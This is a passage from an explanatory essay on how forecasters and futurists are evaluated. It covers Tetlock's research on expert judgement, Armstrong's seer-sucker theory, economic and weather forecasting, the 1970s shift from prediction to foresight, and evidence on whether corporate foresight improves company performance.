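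Fang worries that employers and prize committees don't understand any of this. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, she warns that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

### Fame and confidence

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock similarly reported that the political experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than colleagues who seldom appeared, and tended to be less accurate. Hedgehogs make good guests because they tell one clear story. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) describes foxes as repeatedly adding "although", "but" and "however".

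The finding doesn't show whether the overconfidence or the fame came first. Producers may choose overconfident people, or years of being treated as oracles may make people overconfident. Either way, these experts stayed on the air despite their errors.

However, confidence can make a mistake more damaging. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake. After that, they trusted the hesitant witness more. Confident forecasters may therefore benefit most when nobody keeps score and lose the most credibility when scores are published.

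### Seven defences after a miss

Tetlock also went back to experts whose predictions had failed and asked them what had gone wrong. He sorted their answers into seven defences:

1. **The conditions were never met.** The expert had said that a policy would work if the government carried it out properly, and it didn't.
2. **Something from outside interfered.** The reasoning was sound until an unforeseeable shock upset it.
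3. **It almost happened.** Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the failed coup of August 1991.
4. **It hasn't happened yet.** The prediction is right but the date was too early.
5. **Politics is unpredictable.** Nobody could have done better, so the miss proves nothing.
6. **It was the right mistake to make.** Overestimating Soviet power, for example, was safer than underestimating it.
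7. **Unlikely things sometimes happen.** The expert gave the event a low probability, and it was bad luck that it occurred.

Any of these defences can be true. In 1995 the people of Quebec voted against independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who predicted that Canada would break up was nearly right. But experts who had been wrong used the defences much more than those who had been right. If the vote in Quebec was close to a coin toss, the people who predicted that Canada would survive should have become less confident too. Tetlock also found that the experts who relied most on the defences changed their minds least.

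Gathering more facts does not necessarily help. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) cites Paul Sabin's finding that Ehrlich and Simon each became more dogmatic as they collected information for their own side.

### The seer-sucker theory

Forecasters could not survive on excuses if their clients refused to pay. J. Scott Armstrong (1980) argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* that however much evidence there is that seers do not exist, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". (He is not the Stuart Armstrong who organised the Kurzweil gradings.)

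He claimed that a little expertise improves forecasts of change and that any more is nearly useless. Besides Cowles's work on the stock market, his evidence included these studies:

- Psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to short interviews with three clients and predicted the clients' answers to personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both beat the undergraduates.
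- Twelve health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. They were right between 63 and 86 per cent of the time, and the more experienced ones did no better.
- George Wise checked 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940. People with experience in the relevant field seemed to do only slightly better than outsiders.

Armstrong concluded that clients should hire the cheapest expert or, better still, hire several cheap ones and average their opinions. He admitted that the theory might not hold in every field.

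Much of this evidence has little to do with futurists. In one of his other studies, people tried to tell psychiatric patients from healthy people by their paintings, which is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting. Still, two later studies support parts of his argument. The Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, and on average they were no more accurate than simple benchmarks. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 treatments in an online experiment. Their average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. This supports hiring several experts rather than one, but it also shows that the experts as a group had knowledge worth paying for.

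Tetlock's superforecasters are evidence against the strong version of Armstrong's theory, that no seers exist, because most of them kept their rank from one year to the next. Experts who forecast poorly can also still be useful, and Armstrong himself thought they could help assess the present. Grawitch, in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, accepts that experts often predict badly but thinks this is weaker evidence against expertise than critics suppose.

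### What clients want besides accuracy

Armstrong thought clients might be buying protection from blame. He cited a study of New York courts, which in 87 per cent of cases accepted psychiatrists' judgements of whether a patient was dangerous, although research had repeatedly found that psychiatrists could not predict this. A judge who follows the expert can share the responsibility if something goes wrong.

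In his other example, six Michigan hospitals commissioned experts to forecast how many beds they would need. The administrators were satisfied only when the experts agreed with them. Otherwise they followed their own expectations, which were higher than the experts' in five of the six cases. The hospitals ended up with 50 per cent too many beds. The experts seem to have been closer to the truth, but they did not benefit from it.

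Clients may also care more about consistency than accuracy, in which case a forecaster can lose more by correcting an error than by leaving it alone. Pilmis repeats a story from the economist William Nordhaus about a forecaster who smoothed his forecasts because more accurate but jumpier ones would "drive his customers crazy". President Carter complained that his economic advisers were inconsistent, and joked that he was tempted to prefer the fortune-teller at the Georgia State Fair.

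Some forecasters aren't paid for their predictions. In the Cato Institute's *Where Forecasting Went Right*, an economist recalls contributing for years to Blue Chip Economic Indicators, which sold its contributors' predictions and paid them nothing. He rarely spent more than a few hours on a forecast, and did the *Wall Street Journal* survey as a hobby.

### How economic forecasters keep their credibility

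Sociologists who have studied economic forecasters find that forecasters do much of the work of keeping their clients' trust before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. For *Social Interaction, Emotion, and Economic Forecasting*, Werner Reichmann interviewed 42 economists at partly state-funded institutes in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They draft a forecast from economic models, then discuss it with ministries, central banks, unions and employers, while their own specialists on budgets, jobs, prices and trade adjust their figures until they are all consistent. One participant told him that at the official meeting, the people the institute has already consulted nod and the others watch.

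Reichmann argues that this brings in information the models lack. It also makes the users partly responsible for the forecast, so they have less reason to reject it. If the forecast proves wrong, it helps to justify the forecast and any policy based on it. Robert Evans, whose research Reichmann cites, similarly found that models support forecasting but "do not actually produce forecasts". When a forecast is wrong, the fault may therefore lie in the data, the model or somebody's judgement, and an outsider will struggle to tell which.

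Pilmis (2015), in *What "Being Wrong" Means in the World of Economic Forecasting*, finds that forecasters treat an error differently depending on its size and how many of them made it. They expect small errors and correct them in the next revision. When nearly all of them miss something large, they conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. A forecaster who is wrong alone is at greater risk, because clients can turn to a rival. Pilmis (2016), in *Conventional wisdom about the economic future*, quotes Keynes's remark that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

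However, a shared miss is weak evidence that an event was unforeseeable, because these forecasters see the same statistics at the same time and talk to one another. A junior economist at a bank has good reason to stay near the consensus, while a well-known one can survive a miss and gains more from standing out. Keynes's advice and Lamont's finding about established forecasters therefore conflict less than they seem to.

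Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied technology analysts, such as those at Gartner, which advises companies on what software to buy. They found that analysts help organise a market's expectations, and that some parts of their work face much more scrutiny than others. This makes sense, because a software company that Gartner ranks below its rivals has good reason to complain immediately, while few people have a reason to check an old prediction about how quickly a technology would spread.

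Pilmis, in *Escaping the Reality Test*, compares economic forecasters with the magicians that anthropologists described a century ago. Both are trained, follow set procedures, and produce results that become apparent only later. He isn't calling forecasters frauds, which would be unfair because a growth forecast can be checked in a way that many spells cannot.

### What interviews cannot establish

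Interviews are good evidence of how forecasters explain their errors, but they don't reliably show the consequences. Researchers mostly meet people who are still in the business, so they rarely hear from those who lost their clients. Reichmann found no evidence that politicians can simply order the forecast they want, but few forecasters would admit to providing one.

Forecasters may also be wrong about their own trade. A forecaster at a French bank told Pilmis that public bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revise their forecasts cautiously to avoid panic. He said his own bank could change its forecasts more dramatically, partly because its clients "do not really look backwards". In Pilmis's data, however, the odds of a revision of at least half a percentage point were about twice as high for public institutions as for smaller banks.

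That doesn't quite prove the forecaster wrong. Pilmis took the banks' figures every quarter, while several of the public institutions often published only twice a year. More news therefore built up between their forecasts, and his models don't account for the difference. The figures also can't show whether clients judge forecasters by their past accuracy. A researcher would need records of which clients left and how accurate their forecaster had been.

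### Robert FitzRoy's storm warnings

Forecasters can face serious consequences for an error when people suffer soon afterwards and know whom to blame. In 2009, after months of small tremors near the Italian town of L'Aquila, an official publicly reassured residents after a meeting with scientists. Within a week an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about false reassurance, since nobody can predict the date of an earthquake. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

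Robert FitzRoy, a British naval officer, had faced a milder form of this problem every day. He had captained the *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage, and from 1854 he ran the government's new meteorological department. In October 1859 a storm wrecked the ship *Royal Charter* off Wales and killed about 450 people. FitzRoy had coastal stations telegraph their weather readings to London, and in February 1861 he began to warn ports of gales. When a warning arrived, port staff hoisted large cones and drums that crews could see from their boats. That August he also began publishing daily weather predictions in the newspapers, which he called "forecasts" to make clear that he was not prophesying.

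Readers could check FitzRoy's forecasts within a day or two, and newspapers mocked the failures. Leading scientists objected that he could not state the rules he was using. He killed himself in April 1865. He was also exhausted, ill and short of money, so it is impossible to say how much the criticism contributed.

A committee under the scientist Francis Galton then reviewed the department. In 1866 it reported that the daily forecasts had no sound scientific basis, and publication stopped. The committee judged the storm warnings more favorably, but the Royal Society's scientists took over the work and ended those too in December. Sailors, ports and members of Parliament protested, and the warnings returned the next year in a more cautious form, mostly as reports of storms already observed. Newspaper forecasts did not return until 1879.

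The scientists were judging FitzRoy's method, but sailors cared about the value of his warnings, which could be well worth having even if they were often wrong. If a day in harbour costs a crew *C* and sailing into a gale costs them *L*, they should stay in whenever the chance of that loss is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. If, to invent some figures, the lost day costs £5 and losing the boat costs £500, they should heed any warning that means more than a 1 per cent chance of losing the boat, even before counting their lives.

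### How weather forecasters earned trust

Later weather forecasters still had the advantage of quick results, and they also had the science that FitzRoy lacked. They could use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere would move, with more observations and faster computers every decade. Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago.

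In the mid-1960s American forecasters also began to publish the chance of rain. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked such forecasts in the 1970s and found them very well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year and soon learns whether 70 per cent should have been 60, while a futurist who makes predictions twenty years ahead may get two results in a career.

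Quick feedback alone does not make forecasters skilled. The stock-market forecasters whom Cowles tested got results every day, as weather forecasters do, but showed no skill. Weather forecasters could learn from their mistakes because rain, unlike a share price, is not affected by the forecast.

Even so, commercial forecasters have sometimes skewed their forecasts to suit the audience. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. Viewers blamed the forecaster for unexpected rain but hardly minded carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

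## How futurists moved from prediction to foresight

Many futurists now decline to predict, but in 1967 Olaf Helmer of RAND claimed that a theory of prediction would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry" (quoted in Andersson). He accepted that many futures were possible, but he thought experts could estimate the probability of each.

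Half a century later, the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) drew up a list of what a competent futurist does. Andy Hines, who helped write it, defines the six skills on his blog, Hinesight:

- **Framing:** define the question and describe present conditions.
- **Scanning:** look for early signs of change.
- **Futuring:** identify a baseline future and some alternatives.
- **Visioning:** develop a preferred future and commit to it.
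- **Designing:** make prototypes that help to reach it.
- **Adapting:** help organisations generate options for the alternative futures.

Foresight still includes a little prediction in its "baseline", which usually means the future to expect if present trends continue. But futurists don't have to give the baseline a date or a probability.

Futurists may have moved from prediction to foresight because their forecasts failed, because critics attacked prediction on political grounds, or because clients wanted something else. All of this happened within about fifteen years, so the order of events is some of the best evidence of which cause mattered most.

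### The pragmatic turn

Seefried calls the change of the 1970s a "pragmatic turn". She describes it as a learning process in which futurists who had trusted technological forecasting began to think about its limits. They put more effort into written scenarios and into exercises that helped people imagine futures of their own.

The Berlin Center for Futures Research learned this painfully. Soon after its founding in 1968, it began a computer model that would give West Berlin's government early warning of trouble. The plan was as follows:

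1. The researchers would divide the condition of the city into sectors and choose indicators for each one.
2. Politicians would set a target for every indicator, a date for reaching it and a limit that it should not cross.
3. The computer would give a warning when an indicator approached its limit, and simulate the effects of any decision the politicians were considering.

The researchers thought they could take the targets from the mayor's policy speech, although little in such a speech can be measured. Heinz Hermann Koelle, the center's director, believed that describing a city in this way mainly took effort. Federal officials stopped funding the model in 1972, while it was still at the pilot stage, and the Berlin government did the same in 1974.

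The center also had a federal contract worth two million marks to improve planning in the ministries. It arranged to place four social scientists in four ministries for three months to record how officials prepared decisions. The officials feared that the resulting information system would reduce their freedom to act, and they found the center's reports almost unreadable. The government turned to the management consultants McKinsey, who seemed more practical.

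The clients of both projects could not use the work, and ministries that disliked central planning were glad to see it end. Money for reform also became scarcer after the oil crisis of 1973. Neither project ended because a prediction had turned out wrong. In 1975 the center's new deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, described a humbler role for futures research, which was to prepare the ground for political decisions by studying what might happen and how far governments could influence it.

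### Flechtheim, Jungk and the World Futures Studies Federation

Ossip Flechtheim coined the word "futurology". According to Andersson, he used it to mean a more systematic kind of utopian thinking about the present, not a science of prediction. As a professor in West Berlin, he saw the world divided between two systems he considered equally totalitarian, and he wanted to free the future from both.

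The journalist Robert Jungk was interested in who employed the forecasters. After meeting leading American forecasters at a conference in the mid-1960s, he described them to German readers as cowboys or, worse, social engineers who would manipulate events to suit their science. He and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, set up the organisation Mankind 2000. To explain its purpose, Andersson cites a claim from the time that governments, armies and large companies had commissioned at least four-fifths of all work on the future.

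More accurate forecasts would not answer this objection, because if the powerful pay for nearly all forecasts, they also choose which futures to study, and accuracy gives them a further advantage over everyone else. Jungk's practical answer was the future workshop, in which the people a decision will affect discuss what is wrong, invent solutions freely, and then examine which solutions they could carry out.

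The critics also helped create the World Futures Studies Federation. *A Brief History of the World Futures Studies Federation* (Caldwell and Nelson, 2008) traces it to conferences in Oslo, Kyoto and Bucharest between 1967 and 1972. Its members founded it in Paris in 1973 to promote futures studies in every branch of knowledge, with complete freedom of discussion. Richard Slaughter, a former president, lists the need to "critique power and stand apart from it" among the ideas behind the federation.

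The founders of the World Futures Studies Federation were fairly close to power. The federation records that they included a man from West Germany's interior ministry and Pavel Apostol of Romania's national committee for futures studies. The first president was Bertrand de Jouvenel. His institute, which the Ford Foundation had funded, was the federation's first home.

### Weighing the three causes

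Failed forecasts came too late to explain much of the change. In 1970, few of the dates forecast in RAND's 1964 Delphi study had arrived, and most were more than a decade away. De Jouvenel had already called the study of the future an art, and Shell's planners removed the probabilities from their scenarios before the oil crisis embarrassed other forecasters. *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies* (Kristóf, 2024) treats that crisis as a turning point because it cast doubt on conventional economic predictions, but the crisis probably sped up a change that had already begun. Failed forecasts better explain why futurists did not return to prediction later, when anyone could look up what the experts of the 1960s had expected for 2000.

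The political critics gave the field much of its language, including the plural "futures", and its methods for involving the public. They had less success in changing who funded it. In 1975 the OECD set up a research project called Interfutures. Andersson (2019) argues that the project was meant to draft an alternative to two radical visions: *The Limits to Growth* and the New International Economic Order, a set of demands by developing countries for fairer terms in the world economy. The OECD had accepted the critics' view that people can choose among several futures, and it used futures research to promote a future that suited its members.

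Clients' needs explain more about what futurists sold. The ministries in Bonn feared handing decisions to the Berlin researchers, but officials can use a set of scenarios and still make the decision themselves. The comparison of Sweden and the Netherlands in *Governing the Future* suggests that scenarios also appealed to state planners, who faced doubts about how anyone could know the distant future and who had the right to decide for it. A planner who presents several futures claims less knowledge and leaves the choice to elected politicians.

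On this evidence, clients' needs were the strongest cause of the shift from prediction to foresight in the 1970s, although the best-documented cases involve West German officials and one oil company. The political critique did more to shape university teaching and the way futurists describe themselves. The change was never complete. *The Future Landscape* (Andersson, 2008) describes a range of institutions, from those that claim scientific certainty about the future to those that create knowledge through public debate.

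### What complexity theory added

Complexity theory gave futurists a scientific reason for caution, but most of them were already cautious by then. It deals with systems whose many parts affect one another, so small differences can grow into large ones. Kristóf dates the "evolutionary" approaches to futures studies, which drew on such ideas, to the 1980s and 1990s. The Finnish futurist Mika Mannermaa was a leading advocate of them, and Kuosa (2010), in *Evolution of future studies*, considers his account one of the most solid arguments that the field was heading for a fundamental shift.

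A standard example shows why prediction can fail even when the forecaster knows the exact rule. Let *x* be a number between 0 and 1, and calculate each new value from the last one:

next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. After twenty steps, an error of one part in a million has grown about a millionfold, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps. A society is far more complicated than this system, and nobody knows the rule that governs it.

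However, some features of a system can be predicted even when its details cannot. In the same example, the long-run average of *x* is one half from almost any starting value. Similarly, demographers forecast populations fairly well, although they cannot say who will have children. Complexity is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about 2050, but not to refuse to forecast anything.

### Degrees, an association and a competency model

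Universities began to train futurists while the argument about prediction was still going on. According to Kristóf, Alvin Toffler taught the first course at the New School in New York in 1966, and the University of Massachusetts started the first doctoral programme in 1969. The University of Houston–Clear Lake opened the first master's programme in 1975. In 2007 it renamed the programme from "futures studies" to "foresight", the word clients were using by then. Kristóf dates the first master's programmes in continental Europe to 2010 in Berlin and 2012 in Turku.

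Practitioners founded the APF in 2002. *Building Foresight Capacity* (Hines, Gary and colleagues, 2017) presents the APF's competency model as an answer to what a professional futurist should be able to do. The model has six skills at its centre, with the personal, academic and workplace abilities they depend on below them and the skills for particular industries and jobs above. Houston Foresight's *Updating Framework Foresight with Six APF Competencies* explains how Houston's teachers then adjusted their own method to match. They needed few changes because the model's writers had started from an earlier framework that the Houston method also used.

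Governments have their own training schemes. Policy Horizons Canada (2024), the Canadian government's foresight organisation, describes ten competencies at four levels, from novice to expert. The scheme covers officials who use foresight as well as those who produce it, and the organisation does not expect anyone to become an expert in all ten.

Nobody seems to know how many futurists there are. BetterEvaluation's undated *Association of Professional Futurists (APF)* reports that the association has more than 400 members in 40 countries. Its members work for global corporations, small businesses, consultancies, universities, charities and governments, and some are students. In 2008 the World Futures Studies Federation had about 200 ordinary and student members, 54 fellows and 11 member institutions. It had no paid staff, and Caldwell and Nelson wrote that it was operating in "crisis mode".

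Both bodies are tiny compared with the World Future Society at its peak, but that society was open to anyone interested in the future. Membership figures also leave out the many people who do similar work under other titles, and keynote speakers who call themselves futurists don't need to join a professional body.

### Why the title is still open

The Association of Professional Futurists sells its *Foresight Competency Model* to anyone for five dollars. The model describes skills, but the association has no power to stop people who lack them from working as futurists.

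To license an occupation, a government normally has to say which tasks only licensed people may perform. The APF's task force struggled to identify such tasks when it compared futurists with related fields. On Hinesight, it asked "what exactly is 'ours'" and what futurists share with others. Like futurists, strategists write scenarios, market researchers look for early signs of change, and designers make prototypes.

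A licensing board would also need evidence of bad work. Patients and courts can often recognise a surgeon's mistakes within months, but a client may wait twenty years to learn that a futurist overlooked something. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title through their accuracy scores. Some futurists would also object to a licence on principle. Jungk based his workshops on the assumption that ordinary people are competent to imagine their own futures, which is hard to reconcile with a legal monopoly for experts.

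### Can foresight be wrong?

A critic can object that if futurists predict nothing, nobody can show that they were wrong. Suppose a consultant gives a company four scenarios. The consultant can take credit if one of them resembles what happens, and otherwise can reply that they were never predictions and that the discussion was valuable anyway. The company cannot tell a good consultant from a merely entertaining one, so it may keep paying the wrong one. It also cannot sensibly decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario without some idea of how likely each one is.

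The objection goes a little too far, because scenario writers who build four stories around two uncertainties are betting that other uncertainties matter less. The British scenarios for 2015 that left out social media were poor guides to that part of life, even though their writers had not called them predictions. A reviewer could therefore count the important changes that a set of scenarios missed, but this would unfairly favor long, vague scenarios.

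Futurists usually reply that clients should judge foresight by the decisions it improves. The value of a fire drill, similarly, lies in how people behave during a fire, not in predicting one. Foresight4Food (2026), an initiative on the future of food systems, reflects this view in its guide to high-quality foresight. The criteria include relevance, openness, sound methods and changes in how people think and behave, but the guide has no heading for accuracy.

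This is a reasonable standard, but it also requires evidence. A fire officer can time how quickly people leave a building with and without drills, and futurists need a similar comparison.

### Rohrbeck and Kum's study of company performance

The best-known attempt is Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). In autumn 2008 they invited 467 large European companies to complete a questionnaire about their foresight work, and 83 gave usable answers. Seven years later, they found profit figures for 70 of these companies and changes in market value for 42.

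They did not assume that more foresight is always better. They compared each company's practices with its needs:

1. Managers rated how well their company noticed change, worked out what it meant and experimented with responses. Rohrbeck and Kum converted each rating to a level from 1 to 4 and took the lowest of the three.
2. The managers also rated how complex and how changeable the company's surroundings were. Here the researchers took the higher of the two levels.
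3. They put each company in one of four groups according to the gap between the two results.

| Group in 2008 | Foresight practices | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Matched the need | 16% |
| Neurotic | Exceeded the need | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | About 9% |

Average profitability was 12 per cent, so the vigilant companies were a third more profitable than average. They made up 63 per cent of the most profitable companies in their industries and 24 per cent of the least profitable. Their market value grew by 75 per cent over the seven years, compared with 25 per cent for the whole sample. The neurotic companies' market value fell by 6 per cent.

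Rohrbeck and Kum did no standard significance tests and treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant. But the main result is probably not just luck. They describe ten vigilant companies that were industry leaders in 2015, which suggests a leading group of about 16. If the bottom group was about the same size, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 63 and 24 per cent about one time in thirty.

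It is much harder to say whether foresight caused the difference. Well-managed companies may be good at both foresight and making money. To test this, Rohrbeck and Kum looked at profits in 2008 and found that the best performers that year were less prepared than the worst. This is fair evidence against the simplest version of the objection, since good management should have raised profits in both years.

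Other explanations fit all of these results. A struggling company might appoint ambitious new managers, who set up a foresight unit and also cut costs, replace poor products and invest in research. Profits would then rise over the next seven years even if the foresight unit achieved nothing. Rohrbeck and Kum did not control for research spending, investment, ownership or past performance, and they recommend that later researchers do so with larger samples.

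Another problem is that the researchers collected their answers during the financial crisis, when many share prices had collapsed, so some of the growth in market value by 2015 may have been recovery from an unusually low point. The case studies do not settle the matter either, because the researchers chose companies that had followed the pattern they expected.

Later descriptions of the study are less careful. World Economic Forum (2023) puts the sample at close to 90 companies and says the researchers measured the impact of foresight on performance. On the website of the business school EDHEC, Rohrbeck himself says the study clearly demonstrates that companies benefit from preparing for the future. The study supports the more modest claim that companies whose foresight matched their needs later did better, for reasons that remain uncertain. The APF named the paper its Most Significant Futures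 Work of 2018.

### Later evaluations

Later research has not filled the gap. In *The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation*, Linares-Barbero and De La Vega (2025) reviewed 46 articles and described the research as inconsistent, with little understood about how foresight affects innovation. Their review can't establish cause and effect if the studies it covers weren't designed to test for it.

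Evidence from governments is thinner still. The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) acknowledges that evidence on the impact of foresight is limited and that most case studies describe single projects or units. Oinonen's *How does foresight create impact?* (2025) examines Kela, the Finnish agency that pays social benefits, and notes that public bodies cannot use business measures such as profit. A study of one agency can show how its staff use foresight, but not what they would have decided without it.

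The World Economic Forum also summarises research on organisations that planned together for the uncertainty of Brexit. Participants noticed things they would have missed alone and felt more able to influence events. A good discussion could plausibly have both benefits, but people can feel more in control without making better decisions.

An evaluation task force of the Association of Professional Futurists concluded that the field had been slow to study its own work systematically. Its members also noted that this work takes a long time to show any effect.

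A randomized trial would be the clearest test of foresight training. A government could choose by lot which local agencies receive the training this year and which must wait. Judges who did not know which agencies had been trained could then read their plans and check, using rules written in advance, whether each agency had considered more than one future and prepared for an unwelcome one. They could do this without waiting twenty years, but they would have to follow the agencies for longer to learn whether better plans led to better results.

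Such a trial would need about 95 agencies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if training raised the share of plans that judges approved from 40 to 60 per cent. By comparison, Rohrbeck and Kum had profit figures for 70 companies altogether. But random assignment is possible in this field, as Tetlock's team showed by using it to test forecasting training on its volunteers.
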